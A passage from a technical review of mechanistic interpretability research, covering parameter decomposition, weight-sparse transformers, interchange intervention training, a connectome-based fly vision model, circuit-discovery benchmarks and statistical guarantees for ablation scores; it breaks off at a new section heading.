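However, these transcoders had adapted to the set-up they were trained in. In one set-up, every transcoder receives the original model's activations. In the other, it receives activations that already contain the errors of earlier replacements. Per-layer transcoders trained on original activations raised the loss by 2.9 to 3.5 when they received each other's errors. Those trained with the errors raised it by 1.6 to 2.2 when they received original activations. The pieces raised it by 0.32 to 0.42 in both set-ups and when the researchers replaced one block at a time. This is better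 evidence for the pieces than the original comparison, because a good replacement for a block should work whatever the other blocks do, and the best transcoders were partly correcting for one another.

The number of pieces in use also hardly depends on how many are available. When given between half and four times as many pieces as in the main run, the method used 6,500 to 7,000 by the count in this test, while transcoders used nearly all the features they had. The researchers also looked for features with several close matches in a larger dictionary. They found this for 57% of features in a small per-layer transcoder, but only 2.7% of pieces. The 2.7% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because pieces from different runs rarely match at all.

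### Different seeds, different pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with five random seeds and measured how similar each piece was to its closest counterpart in another run. The average cosine similarity was 0.48 for the directions that pieces write to and 0.52 for those they read from, compared with about 0.13 before training. It was 0.28 for whole pieces, which match only if both directions do. Standard per-layer transcoders scored 0.81 and cross-layer ones 0.61, but the versions trained on the final output scored 0.44 and 0.35.

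The average piece falls well short of the 0.7 that SAE studies often require for a match, so the near-perfect recovery in toy models has not carried over to the language model. Different seeds can also give the same number of pieces without giving the same pieces, just as every split of the identity matrix above had two pieces. The researchers doubt that a single correct decomposition exists. They suggest that there may be a space of equally good ones, and that consistency across seeds matters less than whether a decomposition survives ablations.

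### Circuits and a hand edit

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The researchers searched for the smallest set of pieces that keeps "her" likely even when the other pieces active on the prompt are ablated in the worst-case way. They found a set of 150. One pathway in it carries information about gender from "princess" to the next position through attention in the last layer. Ablating one of this pathway's pieces in the full model changes the top prediction to "his". Another pathway responds to "lost" and makes pronouns more likely.

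Without worst-case ablations, the same search returned six pieces, nearly all from these two pathways. They gave "her" a probability of 0.895 and also worked for "The lady lost". A researcher using ordinary ablations could have reported them as the circuit. Under worst-case ablations, the probability fell below 0.0005, because the six pieces don't suppress pathways that favour other words. Bushnaq and colleagues also take a score above the original model's as a sign that the small circuit is wrong. But the same objection applies to the 150 pieces, which give "her" a probability of 1.000 when run alone. The search rewards a high probability for "her", not a match with the original model's 0.586. Even the 150-piece circuit drops to 0.443 under worst-case ablations.

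A stronger argument for worst-case ablations comes from the prompt "< u , v", which the model continues with ">" with probability 0.547. Removing a set of second-layer attention pieces from the full model lowered this to 0.015, so those pieces matter. Removing them from the circuit, with everything outside it ablated, left the probability near 1.000, which would suggest that they are irrelevant. Under worst-case ablations, the same removal lowered it to 0.021, close to the result in the full model.

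The pieces also made it possible to study attention without assuming that each head is a unit. In the second layer, one piece of the query matrix interacts with one piece of the key matrix to direct attention to recent words. Ablating the query piece greatly reduced this attention in every head where it had been strong. A search over whole heads would have divided this one operation among several components.

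For the hand edit, the researchers picked a piece that is active on the opening character of an emoticon, such as a colon, but rarely on the same character elsewhere. They kept the direction it reads from and replaced the direction it writes to with one that favours the letter "o", so that the model turns emoticons into surprised faces. This worked, with some side effects on other text. They also tried LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method that learns a low-rank change to a weight matrix. Trained on 947 examples, LoRA had fewer side effects than the hand edit for the same success rate. With only 10 examples, it did better than the hand edit on the surrounding words but worse on text in general.

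Bushnaq and colleagues call the example cherry-picked, since they chose a task with a few dedicated pieces. The edit is good evidence that the piece detects where emoticons occur, but it provides little evidence about what the piece originally wrote, because it discarded that half of the piece.

### What the combination leaves open

Each half of the method excludes a degenerate answer that the other would allow. Treating the entire network as a single part would pass every ablation test, because that part's importance is always 1 and it is never removed. The penalties on rank and importance rule this out. Another degenerate answer has a separate part for each input, which reproduces the right output for that input, plus one leftover part to make the sum correct. This lookup table would be very sparse, but it fails when an ablation leaves some of the unused parts switched on. Combining the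 two halves also helps with a problem in ordinary interventions, which require researchers to know in advance which direction to change. Here, the method learns the directions during training by testing the effect of removing them.

The method still assumes that the network is modular, meaning that it has separable mechanisms and does not use all of them on every input. It also assumes that rank is a fair measure of simplicity. Since rank applies to one matrix at a time, a computation spread over two layers can look more complex than the same computation in one layer. Bushnaq and colleagues say they have no general measure of how simple a piece's computation is.

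A mechanism that spans several matrices can be seen only after a separate step groups the pieces. The grouping minimises a description length, to which each use of a group adds log₂(k) + α·R, where k is the number of groups and R is the total rank of the group's pieces. α determines how often two pieces must occur together before they merge. With 10,000 groups and two equally common pieces, they merge at α = 6.6 if each occurs with the other more than half the time, while at α = 60 they must occur together about 90% of the time. The researchers did not tune α carefully and mostly interpreted the pieces without grouping them. Their procedure compares pieces only at the same position in the text, so it can miss a mechanism whose parts act on different words.

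The results also depend on the data, because a piece that matters only for inputs absent from the training text would count as removable everywhere. Removing a piece from the weights also makes a piece that only supplies a constant seem important, which is a known weakness of zero ablation. The circuit for "< u , v" includes one such piece, which is active almost everywhere and probably sets the typical size of activations.

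None of the three papers contains a uniqueness theorem. The closest is a remark in the 2025 paper by Bushnaq and colleagues that, under ideal conditions, any importance penalty above zero should make the desired decomposition the best one. The paper does not prove this, and it would not exclude ties even if true. Ties are certain when every input uses the whole matrix, as with the identity matrix when both neurons vary freely. The method can then identify at most the block as a whole.

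Redundancy produces another tie. In the earlier network, either of two copies of the input is enough to produce the output. If the copies come from different weight matrices, no rank-one piece can cover both. When the input is 1, the method can give one copy an importance of 1 and the other 0, and every permitted ablation then leaves the output unchanged. Swapping the importances works equally well and has the same penalty, so minimizing the loss doesn't determine which copy counts as important.

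## What if the structure is imposed in training or known from outside?

Sparse autoencoders and parameter decomposition search for simple parts in a network that nobody trained to have them, and they may return simple parts even if the network works differently. Researchers can avoid this problem by building the structure into the network. They can force most weights to be zero during training, train chosen activations to act as an algorithm's variables, or copy the wiring from an animal's brain.

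### Transformers with most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest entries in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the fraction they kept to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. They also allowed only a quarter of the activations to be nonzero.

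Each neuron has so few nonzero weights that it can read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream. Spreading a concept over many neurons uses up scarce connections, so training discourages it. The constraint should also make individual coordinates meaningful. An ordinary network's output stays the same under certain changes of coordinates, but in a sparse network those changes would turn most of the zero weights into nonzero ones.

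Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or a double quote. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15, or a typical probability of about 86% for the right answer. The search learns which nodes to keep by minimising the task loss plus a penalty on the number of nodes. It mean-ablates the others, replacing each one's activation with its average over the training text.

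These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with a similar loss on the training text. Ablating only a circuit's nodes badly damaged the full model's performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron responds to any opening quote, and another is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening quote, then copies the second signal to the end of the string. These neurons and attention channels have only 41 connections in the whole network, so Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could work out the circuit without data from the task. They expect this to be difficult for a circuit that counts nested brackets, whose components have about 1,500 connections.

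The bracket circuit averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text and treats a high average as a sign of a nested list. A long list should therefore dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The full model makes this predicted mistake, which is better evidence for the mechanism than the circuit's small size.

The main disadvantage is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, partly because today's chips work best on dense blocks of numbers. For a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero makes circuits smaller but the model less capable. Enlarging the model without adding nonzero weights makes circuits smaller and also improves capability. As of November 2026, Barez and colleagues still considered it difficult to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions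 of nonzero weights.

### Small circuits that misdescribe the model

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the experiment with models trained on short stories. The sparse models again had smaller circuits in most cases. Drori then tried a nonsense task, in which the circuit had to continue "when rita went to the woods," with "when", and the same sentence about a man with "is". A circuit of about 30 nodes did this with over 95% accuracy, while the ordinary task of choosing between "she" and "he" required about 10 nodes. The model had no reason to learn the nonsense rule, so pruning probably assembled the circuit from parts that normally do something else.

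Pruning can also find the wrong rule for a real task. One of Drori's models usually completes "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him". Two rules give this answer:

- use the gender of the first name;
- use the opposite gender to the second name.

The two rules always agree if the two names have different genders, as they did in all the sentences Drori used for pruning. If both names are male, the first rule gives "him" and the second gives "her". The full model was right on 81% of such same-gender sentences, so it must mostly use something like the first rule. Drori ran the pruning 100 times, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits followed the second rule and almost always failed on same-gender sentences.

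Drori blames the pruning method, not sparse training. Drori used zero ablation because it gave smaller circuits (mean ablation needed about 100 nodes for the pronoun task), but thinks mean ablation might have been more faithful. However, Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits, which they found with mean ablation, do not pass a stricter test called *causal scrubbing*. This test replaces supposedly irrelevant activations with values from other inputs and swaps activations that supposedly mean the same thing. In a comment on Drori's post, a developer of parameter decomposition recommends worst-case ablations of the discarded nodes instead.

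Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoid pruning by studying one weight at a time. They set the weight to zero and record where the model's predictions change. A language model then proposes a rule for when the weight matters, such as "on a word that follows a quotation mark". To test the rule, they remove the weight everywhere except where the rule applies, and calculate

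recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight kept only where the rule applies − normal loss) / (loss without the weight − normal loss)

A good rule has a recovery near 1, and keeping the weight only where the rule does *not* apply should recover almost nothing. On new text, 15.0% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models reliably passed both tests, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. Sparsity helps, but most nonzero weights in the sparse models still have no simple description. Even a successful rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it computes.

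Another approach restricts activations instead of weights. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) limits how many neurons in each MLP block can be active at once, and its neurons get high automated interpretability scores. These scores are weaker evidence than an ablation, since sparse autoencoders trained on random networks can also score well.

### Training a network to follow an algorithm

Sparsity limits the mechanisms a network can learn but does not choose one. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, introduced *interchange intervention training* (IIT), which does. Distributed alignment search keeps the network fixed and learns a map to the algorithm, whereas IIT fixes the map and trains the network. The researcher assigns a variable V of the algorithm to a set of neurons N, and training minimises

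L = sum over input pairs (b, s) of Loss(algorithm's output on b with V taken from s, network's output on b with N taken from s)

Researchers usually add the ordinary loss on the task.

One of their examples is a network that computes "x1 and x2" for inputs of 0 or 1:

h1 = 0.45·x1 + 0.05·x2
h2 = 0.05·x1 + 0.5·x2
output = true if h1 + h2 > 1

The network is right on all four inputs. Suppose we want h1 to represent x1 and h2 to represent x2. If we copy h1 from the input (1, 0) into a run on (0, 1), both variables should be true, and so should the output. But the sum is 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95, so the output is false. The sum reaches the threshold only with the small contributions of 0.05. Of the 32 possible tests, 26 match the algorithm, which gives an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 81.25%.

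A single training step on one failed test increased the two large weights to about 0.50 and 0.55 and lowered the threshold to about 0.95. All 32 tests then matched. The 0.05 weights did not change, so each neuron still responds slightly to the other input, but too weakly to change any answer.

Geiger and colleagues proved that if the loss is zero for every pair of inputs, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network under the chosen map. In practice, training uses only a sample of pairs, so the abstraction may not hold for other inputs. They tested whether it does using images of four handwritten digits, where the top-left digit determines which of the other three to report. The training images left out certain digits in certain positions, and the test images included them.

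| Training method | Correct on test images | IIA on test images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 20.6% |
| Ordinary, plus predicting the algorithm's variables | 0.0% | 20.5% |
| Ordinary, plus images made by swapping digits | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| IIT, with swaps only within a position | 0.1% | 16.9% |
| IIT, with swaps between positions too | 93.9% | 94.9% |

IIT with swaps only within a position had an IIA of 99.5% on the training images, but this near-perfect match did not generalize to new images. Swaps between positions helped because they trained the network to process a digit the same way wherever it appears.

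The map also has to suit the architecture. In this task, each variable had to be mapped to a location directly above its own quarter of the image, and mapping to layers near the output did not work. A network can also answer correctly without having the intended structure. In a task about the logical relation between two sentences, training on extra examples gave perfect accuracy but very low IIA, while IIT achieved nearly 100% on both.

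IIT places no condition on neurons outside the map. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, illustrate this with a network that should compute 3x + 2. For example, it could use three units:

h1 = 3x + 2, h2 = x, h3 = −x, and y = h1 + h2 + h3

Suppose only h1 is in the map. Copying its value from another input always gives the right answer, because h2 and h3 cancel. But copying h2 alone changes the output, even though nothing in the algorithm corresponds to h2.

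Gupta and colleagues therefore add a second loss, which penalises the network if swapping a component outside the map makes the answer wrong. In their tests, components outside the map had little effect after training with this loss, whereas some had large effects after ordinary IIT. The second loss covers only inputs from the task, so these components may still affect the output on other inputs.

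### A network wired like a fly's visual system

A *connectome* is a map of the neurons in a brain and the connections between them. In 2024, Lappalainen and colleagues used the fruit fly's connectome to build flyvis, a model of its visual system with 64 cell types, about 45,000 neurons and 1.5 million connections. They trained 50 models with this wiring to estimate motion in film clips. Training adjusted only 734 parameters in each network, of which 604 were connection strengths. All the connections from one cell type to another form a *connection class* and share one strength. A separate decoder turns the network's activity into an estimate of motion.

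Dhawan (2026), in *FlyHack*, tested how much a conclusion about mechanism still depends on the researcher's choices and on which of the 50 models they study. The main test concerned T4 and T5 cells, the fly's motion detectors, which have eight subtypes that prefer different directions. For each subtype, Dhawan calculated

selectivity = (R_pref − R_null) / (|R_pref| + |R_null|)

where R_pref is the response to motion in the preferred direction and R_null is the response to the opposite direction. A reduced network passed if at least six subtypes kept half their original selectivity and a preferred direction within 45 degrees of the original.

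The search began with 21 cell types, including the photoreceptors and the T4 and T5 cells, and added others one at a time. It succeeded within 15 additions in 25 of the 50 models. Mi1 was added in all 25, but the other additions varied. Keeping just the 32 types in the motion pathway known from anatomy was enough in only four models. Dhawan had predicted it would be enough in at least seven of the first ten, but it was enough in one.

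Silencing the T4 and T5 cells also affected the models differently. In 40 models, the motion estimate stayed close to the original on at most two of eight test clips, but in two others it stayed close on six. This test is hard to interpret because silencing these cells also removes eight of the decoder's 34 inputs.

A model may have a small circuit even if the search fails to find one, because the search adds only one type at a time. Still, the models learned different things. Across all 50 models, only 190 of 400 preferred directions were within 45 degrees of those in real flies, and the same subtype could match the fly in one model but not in another.

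The size of the circuit also depended on how Dhawan described it. In the first ten models, the search by cell type succeeded six times, after adding four to nine types. These types included 71 to 164 connection classes, but 13 to 31 were enough after pruning. A search that added connection classes one at a time never succeeded within 60 additions in any of the ten models. Most pruning steps were too close to call, so another run could have kept different connections.

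The passing criterion had no upper limit on response strength. When Dhawan also required the difference between R_pref and R_null to stay between half and twice its original size, only two of the six cell-type sets still passed.

Another experiment gave a misleading result because of the values used for ablation. Dhawan replaced each removed connection's signal with its average over the same clip, then looked for a set of connections that preserved the motion estimate. The search succeeded in 16 of 20 cases, with a median of 4.5 connections, but only three of these sets contained any path from the photoreceptors to the decoder. The replacement values carried information about the clip, so Dhawan used averages from other clips in the main experiments.

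### What known structure leaves for interventions

A missing connection can rule out a proposed circuit without an experiment. If no path leads from the photoreceptors to the decoder, the circuit cannot be processing the image, however well it passes an ablation test. But a connection that does exist shows only that an influence is possible. The string-closing circuit has so few connections that reading them may be enough, though this seems unlikely to work for most behaviours.

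Knowing the structure also makes interventions easier to design. In flyvis, Dhawan could measure the effect of each connection class separately and use the results to check attribution patching. The choice of intervention still mattered even though every connection was known. Estimates designed for replacing a signal with its average from other clips had a correlation of 0.87 with the measured effects of that replacement, while estimates designed for zero ablation had a correlation of only 0.13 with the same effects.

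IIT differs because its structural knowledge comes from interventions. Someone who receives the trained network still has to test it on new inputs and on components outside the map.

The differences between the 50 flyvis models don't matter for understanding a single model, but they do for learning about the fly, because all 50 fit the connectome. Dhawan cites theoretical work showing that wiring alone often doesn't determine a network's activity, but that recordings from a few well-chosen neurons can resolve this.

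### From constrained networks to ordinary ones

Gao and colleagues tried to connect their sparse models to dense ones through *bridges*, which translate activations between the two. They trained a sparse model and its bridges to match an existing dense model layer by layer. They then changed a coordinate for quote type in the sparse model from "double" to "single" and translated this change into the dense model, which became much more likely to output a single quote. A second edit, for whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. These results show that the translated directions can control the dense model. But the researchers trained the sparse model to match the dense one, so the results are weak evidence that dense models develop the same circuits on their own.

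Removing weights after training does not seem to have the same benefit. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) compared a vision transformer with four versions that had most of their weights pruned. At equal fidelity, the pruned versions' circuits included a larger share of the model's nodes, by 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points. The pruned models were much less sparse than those of Gao and colleagues, so the different results might be due to the degree of sparsity as well as when it was imposed.

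Some constraints reduce a model's performance much less than weight sparsity does. When Miller and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B around features with a penalty on overlap, its accuracy on maths problems was about the same as without the penalty. This makes it more practical to constrain a useful model, but it doesn't make it easier to learn about the original model.

The bracket-counting error is more direct evidence of similarity, because dense models of similar ability also fail on long lists. However, models with different mechanisms can share a weakness. In Dhawan's experiments, ordinary convolutional networks without the fly's wiring responded to one motion illusion much as flyvis did. Under some conditions, they output the opposite of the true direction.

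## How is a claimed recovery checked?

Researchers can test a search method by running it on a network they trained to follow a chosen algorithm, then comparing what it finds with that algorithm. For ordinary networks the algorithm is unknown, so researchers rely on scores and have to check that the scores can be trusted.

### Networks with a known mechanism

The most direct way to know a network's mechanism is to write it into the network. *Tracr* (2023) presents a compiler that turns a short, readable program into the weights of a transformer. One such program computes the fraction of tokens up to each position that are "x". The compiler assigns the program's steps to attention heads and MLP blocks, so the correct circuit is known before anyone searches for it.

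Unlike trained networks, compiled networks have mostly zero weights and activations, have no superposition, and use only a small part of their activations. Gupta and colleagues argue that such networks are too unrealistic for tuning search methods. In InterpBench, they therefore use the compiled network only as a specification, and train a new transformer to follow the same program with their stricter form of interchange intervention training. The new network has extra attention heads, so some heads lie outside the circuit. Training continues until, on validation data, every swap inside the circuit gives the program's answer and no swap outside it changes the output.

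Of the collection's 86 models, 85 follow compiled programs and one follows a simplified version of the circuit for indirect object identification (IOI). GPT-4 wrote 26 of the programs.

Most search methods give each connection a score. Gupta and colleagues measure how well these scores agree with the known circuit using the *area under the ROC curve* (AUROC). The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen connection inside the circuit scores higher than a randomly chosen one outside it. Suppose two inside connections score 0.9 and 0.4, and three outside connections score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The inside connection scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.83. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 on average.

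On 16 of the models, automatic circuit discovery (ACDC) clearly beat subnetwork probing, which learns a mask of parts to keep. Earlier comparisons had used only a few tasks, including some whose circuits people had found by hand, and could not establish which method was better. Edge attribution patching did poorly, possibly because the models were trained so thoroughly that their gradients were very small. With integrated gradients, it was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC.

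A high AUROC shows that a method finds the right connections, but not what those connections compute. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) notes that explaining this still depends largely on human analysis, and uses InterpBench to build a test for automated explanations. Published circuits are less suitable for this test because a language model may remember their explanations.

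Checking against a known answer has limits. The models are very small and each performs one task. Their training ensures that parts outside the circuit don't affect the output when those parts take values from other inputs. When Gupta and colleagues set the same parts to zero, some did affect the output. This may only confirm that zero ablation is unreliable, but they accept that it could also mean the specified circuits are "not entirely true". Even in these models, what counts as the mechanism depends partly on the type of intervention.

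### A shared benchmark for language models

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares methods on ordinary language models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1 8B. One of its two tracks tests whether a method can find the circuit behind a behaviour, such as IOI, arithmetic or answering multiple-choice questions. The other tests whether a method can find where a model stores a given variable, and scores most answers by interchange intervention accuracy (IIA).

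The circuit track starts from a measure of faithfulness,

f = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(full model) − m(empty))

where m is the logit difference and the empty circuit has every component ablated. Each method supplies circuits of several sizes, which gives a curve of f against size. The *circuit performance ratio* (CPR) is the area under this curve, and higher is better. The *circuit-model distance* (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line f = 1, and lower is better.

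If f is 1.5 at every size, CPR is high, at 1.5, but CMD is 0.5 because the circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the model does. If f is 0.9 at every size, CPR falls to 0.9 while CMD improves to 0.1. Mueller and colleagues suggest CMD for explaining the whole algorithm, including the parts that work against the right answer.

Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients did best on average on both measures. The benchmark also includes one model trained to contain a known IOI circuit, which allows a comparison between CMD and agreement with the truth:

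| Method | AUROC, known circuit (higher is better) | CMD, GPT-2 Small on IOI (lower is better) | CMD, Qwen-2.5 on IOI (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Attribution patching, average values | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Attribution patching, values from a paired input | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Same, with gradients integrated over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
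| Same, with gradients integrated over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

Exact patching had the best CMD on GPT-2 Small but did worse than random scores at finding the known circuit. It takes so long to run that Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for it, which may partly explain the poor result. It also tests connections one at a time, which misses interactions. This comparison includes only one known circuit, and random scores came out at 0.44 instead of 0.5, so small differences in the AUROC column mean little. Still, a low CMD on one network does not guarantee that a method will find the true connections in another.

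In the variable track, distributed alignment search (DAS) did best. In Gemma-2 2B, when the variable was a city's continent, DAS had an average IIA of 75%, compared with 66% for selected neurons and 64% for selected sparse autoencoder features. The autoencoder features were generally no better than neurons. DAS had an advantage in this comparison because it was the only method that learned its directions from the proposed algorithm.

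No method convincingly found a variable for carrying the one when adding numbers. Mueller and colleagues hoped that more complex feature spaces would do better. Later work with a more flexible map found a carry variable in Llama-3.1-8B. This variable is probably a parasite feature, but it would still score well on a leaderboard based on IIA.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a community competition on the same benchmark. One circuit submission did especially well on CMD by discarding connections with unstable effects, and another had the best CPR after averaging the scores of four methods. In the variable track, adding a nonlinear step to DAS raised the average IIA for a city's country in Llama-3.1 8B from 58% to 70%. Arad and colleagues warn that a nonlinear method like this might find features that are not in the model, and ask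 for further controls.

Results from 2026 also depend on the measure. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) changed how the attribution methods compute gradients. On Llama 3.1, this gave a better CMD than the original benchmark's methods on three tasks and the second-best on the other two. In October, *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) compared JuntaLearner, a search method that accounts for interactions between components, with a rival, MAttr, on 12 combinations of model and task. MAttr had the higher CPR, mostly because its circuits overshot the full model. JuntaLearner did much better on CMD, where its average works out to about 0.24, against 0.92 for MAttr.

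### When the score prefers the worse circuit

A better search helps only if the score can recognise a better circuit. In October 2026, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested this by comparing pairs of circuits of equal size. They used two measures:

F = −(average KL divergence between the model's predictions and the circuit's)
Q = share of answers on which the circuit agrees with the model

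Geng and colleagues computed the faithfulness score F on 100 validation prompts and Q on 100 other prompts. A pair of circuits is *misranked* if one has the higher Q but the other has the higher F. They always used resampling ablation for Q, but for F they tried resampling, mean and zero ablation.

The first test used no search methods. In published circuits for four tasks, between one component and 75% of the components were replaced with others from the same model, and the results were compared. With resampling, F misranked 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs, depending on the task. For ten InterpBench models, the range was 0.7% to 16.3%.

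Changing the replacement values made a large difference on Greater-Than, a task in which GPT-2 Small has to complete a range of years with a later year. Here Q counts valid answers, not agreement with the model. The misranking rate rose from 4.4% with resampling to 53.4% with zeros, which is about what random ranking would give. In the misranked pairs, the circuit with the better score had a Q that was 25.5 percentage points lower on average. Zeros worked better than average values when Geng and colleagues compared the published IOI circuit with edited versions. F misranked 3.9% of those pairs with zeros and 33.9% with average values.

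They then ran four search methods 30 times on each task and compared the circuits that each method returned. These are the misranking rates for the four tasks with published circuits:

| Search method | Resampling | Average values | Zeros | Mean loss in Q when misranked (resampling) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% | 1.8 points |
| Same, with integrated gradients | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% | 1.1 points |
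| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% | 0.9 points |
| Subnetwork probing on connections | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% | 2.0 points |

With resampling, the worse circuit scored better in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs. Changing the score didn't help much. Across all four methods, the rate was 18.0% for KL divergence, 16.4% for the logit difference and 17.6% for a difference in probabilities.

However, the losses under resampling are small. Geng and colleagues ran each test prompt three times with different replacement signals, so a loss of one to two points amounts to only about three to six of 300 runs. Chance differences between the two sets of prompts could account for some of these misrankings. F and Q also measure different things, since a small change in probabilities can flip an answer and a large one can leave it unchanged. The results with zeros as the replacement are harder to dismiss because many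 of the losses are much larger.

Q compares behaviour under resampling and doesn't measure whether a circuit has the right structure. The jump on Greater-Than therefore shows that using zeros and using resampling lead to different judgements about which circuits are good. Some evidence favours resampling, because the known InterpBench circuits have a Q of 97% to 100%, and Q generally falls as more of a reference circuit is replaced. But a high Q can't identify the true circuit. For one InterpBench model, the known circuit scored 97.3%, while 30 different circuits of the same size from attribution patching with integrated gradients averaged 99.8%, so choosing by Q would usually have meant rejecting the true mechanism. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can match the model's answers without recovering its mechanism.

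They attribute the misranking to *context distortion*. Ablation replaces the signals that a circuit's components normally receive from the rest of the network, so a circuit may score well because it works with the replacement signals, not because it resembles the model's normal computation. Neuroscience has a similar problem. Hu and colleagues describe how suddenly silencing one brain region in a zebra finch disrupts its song, whereas permanently destroying the region causes only a temporary deficit. The sudden silencing also disturbs downstream circuits.

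To test this explanation, Geng and colleagues selected 100 misranked pairs in which the circuit F ranked higher was at least half a point worse on Q and the misranking persisted on the held-out prompts. They left both circuits unchanged but restored the intact model's signals on some connections outside them. In 96 cases, they found a restoration that made F rank the better circuit higher on both sets of prompts. In 60 cases, it was enough to restore signals at the smallest level, typically the inputs to a single component.

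This is good evidence that the replaced signals influence the ranking, but weaker evidence that they are the main cause of misranking, because the search tried up to 50 restorations per pair and the pairs were not a random sample. Measuring how often the same search can reverse a correct ranking would provide a useful comparison. The restored signals may also carry information that the circuit could not compute by itself, so Geng and colleagues don't propose restoration as a new score.

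### How much depends on the sample?

Even with an agreed score, the circuit a search returns may depend on which prompts the researchers used. In the experiments by Geng and colleagues, each of the 30 runs had its own seed and 100 prompts for the search. On IOI, each of the four methods returned 30 different circuits. On a task about acronyms, whose circuits have only eight heads, attribution patching with integrated gradients returned four different circuits.

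Part of the variation comes from connections whose estimated effect changes sign between samples, so they seem to help the right answer in some samples and hurt it in others. The team that did well on CMD in the shared task used *bootstrapping* to filter these out. It drew new samples from the existing data, recalculated every effect, and kept only connections whose sign was consistent. This removes noise but not bias, because in the earlier network with two identical copies of the input, every sample would give the same misleading result that removing either copy has no effect.

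Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, apply simple statistics to a stricter kind of test. They split both the network and the proposed algorithm into matching steps, with functions that translate activations into the algorithm's symbols and back. The explanation then has to pass four checks:

- running the algorithm up to any step gives the same symbols as running the network that far;
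- each step of the algorithm gives the right symbols when it starts from the network's own state;
- replacing the network's first steps with the algorithm's leaves the final answer unchanged;
- replacing any single step leaves the final answer unchanged.

The cumulative checks matter because small errors add up. If each of 20 steps is wrong on 2% of inputs and the errors never coincide, the complete algorithm can be wrong on 40%. Unlike IIA, the first two checks also test the intermediate steps directly. For each check, Palumbo and colleagues count how many test inputs fail and calculate a confidence interval for the true failure rate. If none of 300 random inputs fails, for example, we can be 95% confident the rate is below about 1%. They applied the checks to small transformers trained on modular addition and on a logic problem. The checks require an explanation of every step, which nobody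 has for a large language model.

### Guarantees that survive repeated checking

An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid only if researchers decide in advance how many interventions to run. Suppose they instead check the results after every 100 interventions and stop as soon as the score seems high enough. Each check gives them another chance to stop on a score that is high by luck, so the stated 95% coverage no longer holds.

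In July 2026, Asiaee proposed guarantees that hold however often researchers check and whenever they stop. The researcher first has to define the quantity precisely:

θ = average of score Y over inputs drawn from D and interventions drawn from Π

where D is a stated distribution of inputs, Π is a stated distribution of interventions, and Y lies between 0 and 1. With n tests fixed in advance and an allowed error probability δ, a standard interval extends on either side of the measured average by

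√(log(2/δ) / 2n)

For 2,000 tests and δ = 0.05, this is 0.030. To allow for stopping at any time, we can divide δ among all possible stopping points, giving the nth one 6δ/(π²n²), so that the shares sum to δ. The interval after 2,000 tests then extends 0.070 on either side of the estimate.

Asiaee gets much narrower intervals from a method based on betting. For each possible value of θ, a hypothetical gambler starts with $1 and bets on the coming scores at odds that would be fair if that value were correct. If it is correct, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20, so researchers can rule out the value if the gambler does reach $20. When the scores vary little, researchers can rule out wrong values quickly. On the IOI task, the interval extended by only about 0.005 after 2,000 tests.

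Researchers may also focus on interventions that seem likely to cause failures, as long as they reweight the results. If they run one kind of intervention twice as often as it would occur under Π, each result of that kind counts half as much. Choosing the best of many results needs a separate correction. For example, someone who scans all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small could allow an error probability of 0.05/144 for each head.

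The guarantee covers only the score under the stated Π. Asiaee compressed a layer of an image classifier from 512 units to 256, then compared the compressed and original networks while swapping activations between images. When each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, the best compressed version agreed with the original 99.0% of the time, and 64 tests were enough to certify agreement above 90%. When the chance was 50%, the same compressed network agreed with the original 68.9% of the time.

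A certificate also doesn't show that an explanation is unique. Asiaee used activation patching to test five IOI circuits with between 3 and 13 heads, and all five were certified to recover at least 95% of the clean behaviour on average. They can't all be *the* circuit, and passing the test is no reason to think that any of them is. The score is also capped at 100%, so it would not reveal the overshooting that CMD penalises. Asiaee states that the method addresses estimation and not identification, meaning it measures a chosen quantity reliably but cannot show that the quantity captures the mechanism.

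### Do researchers state their assumptions?

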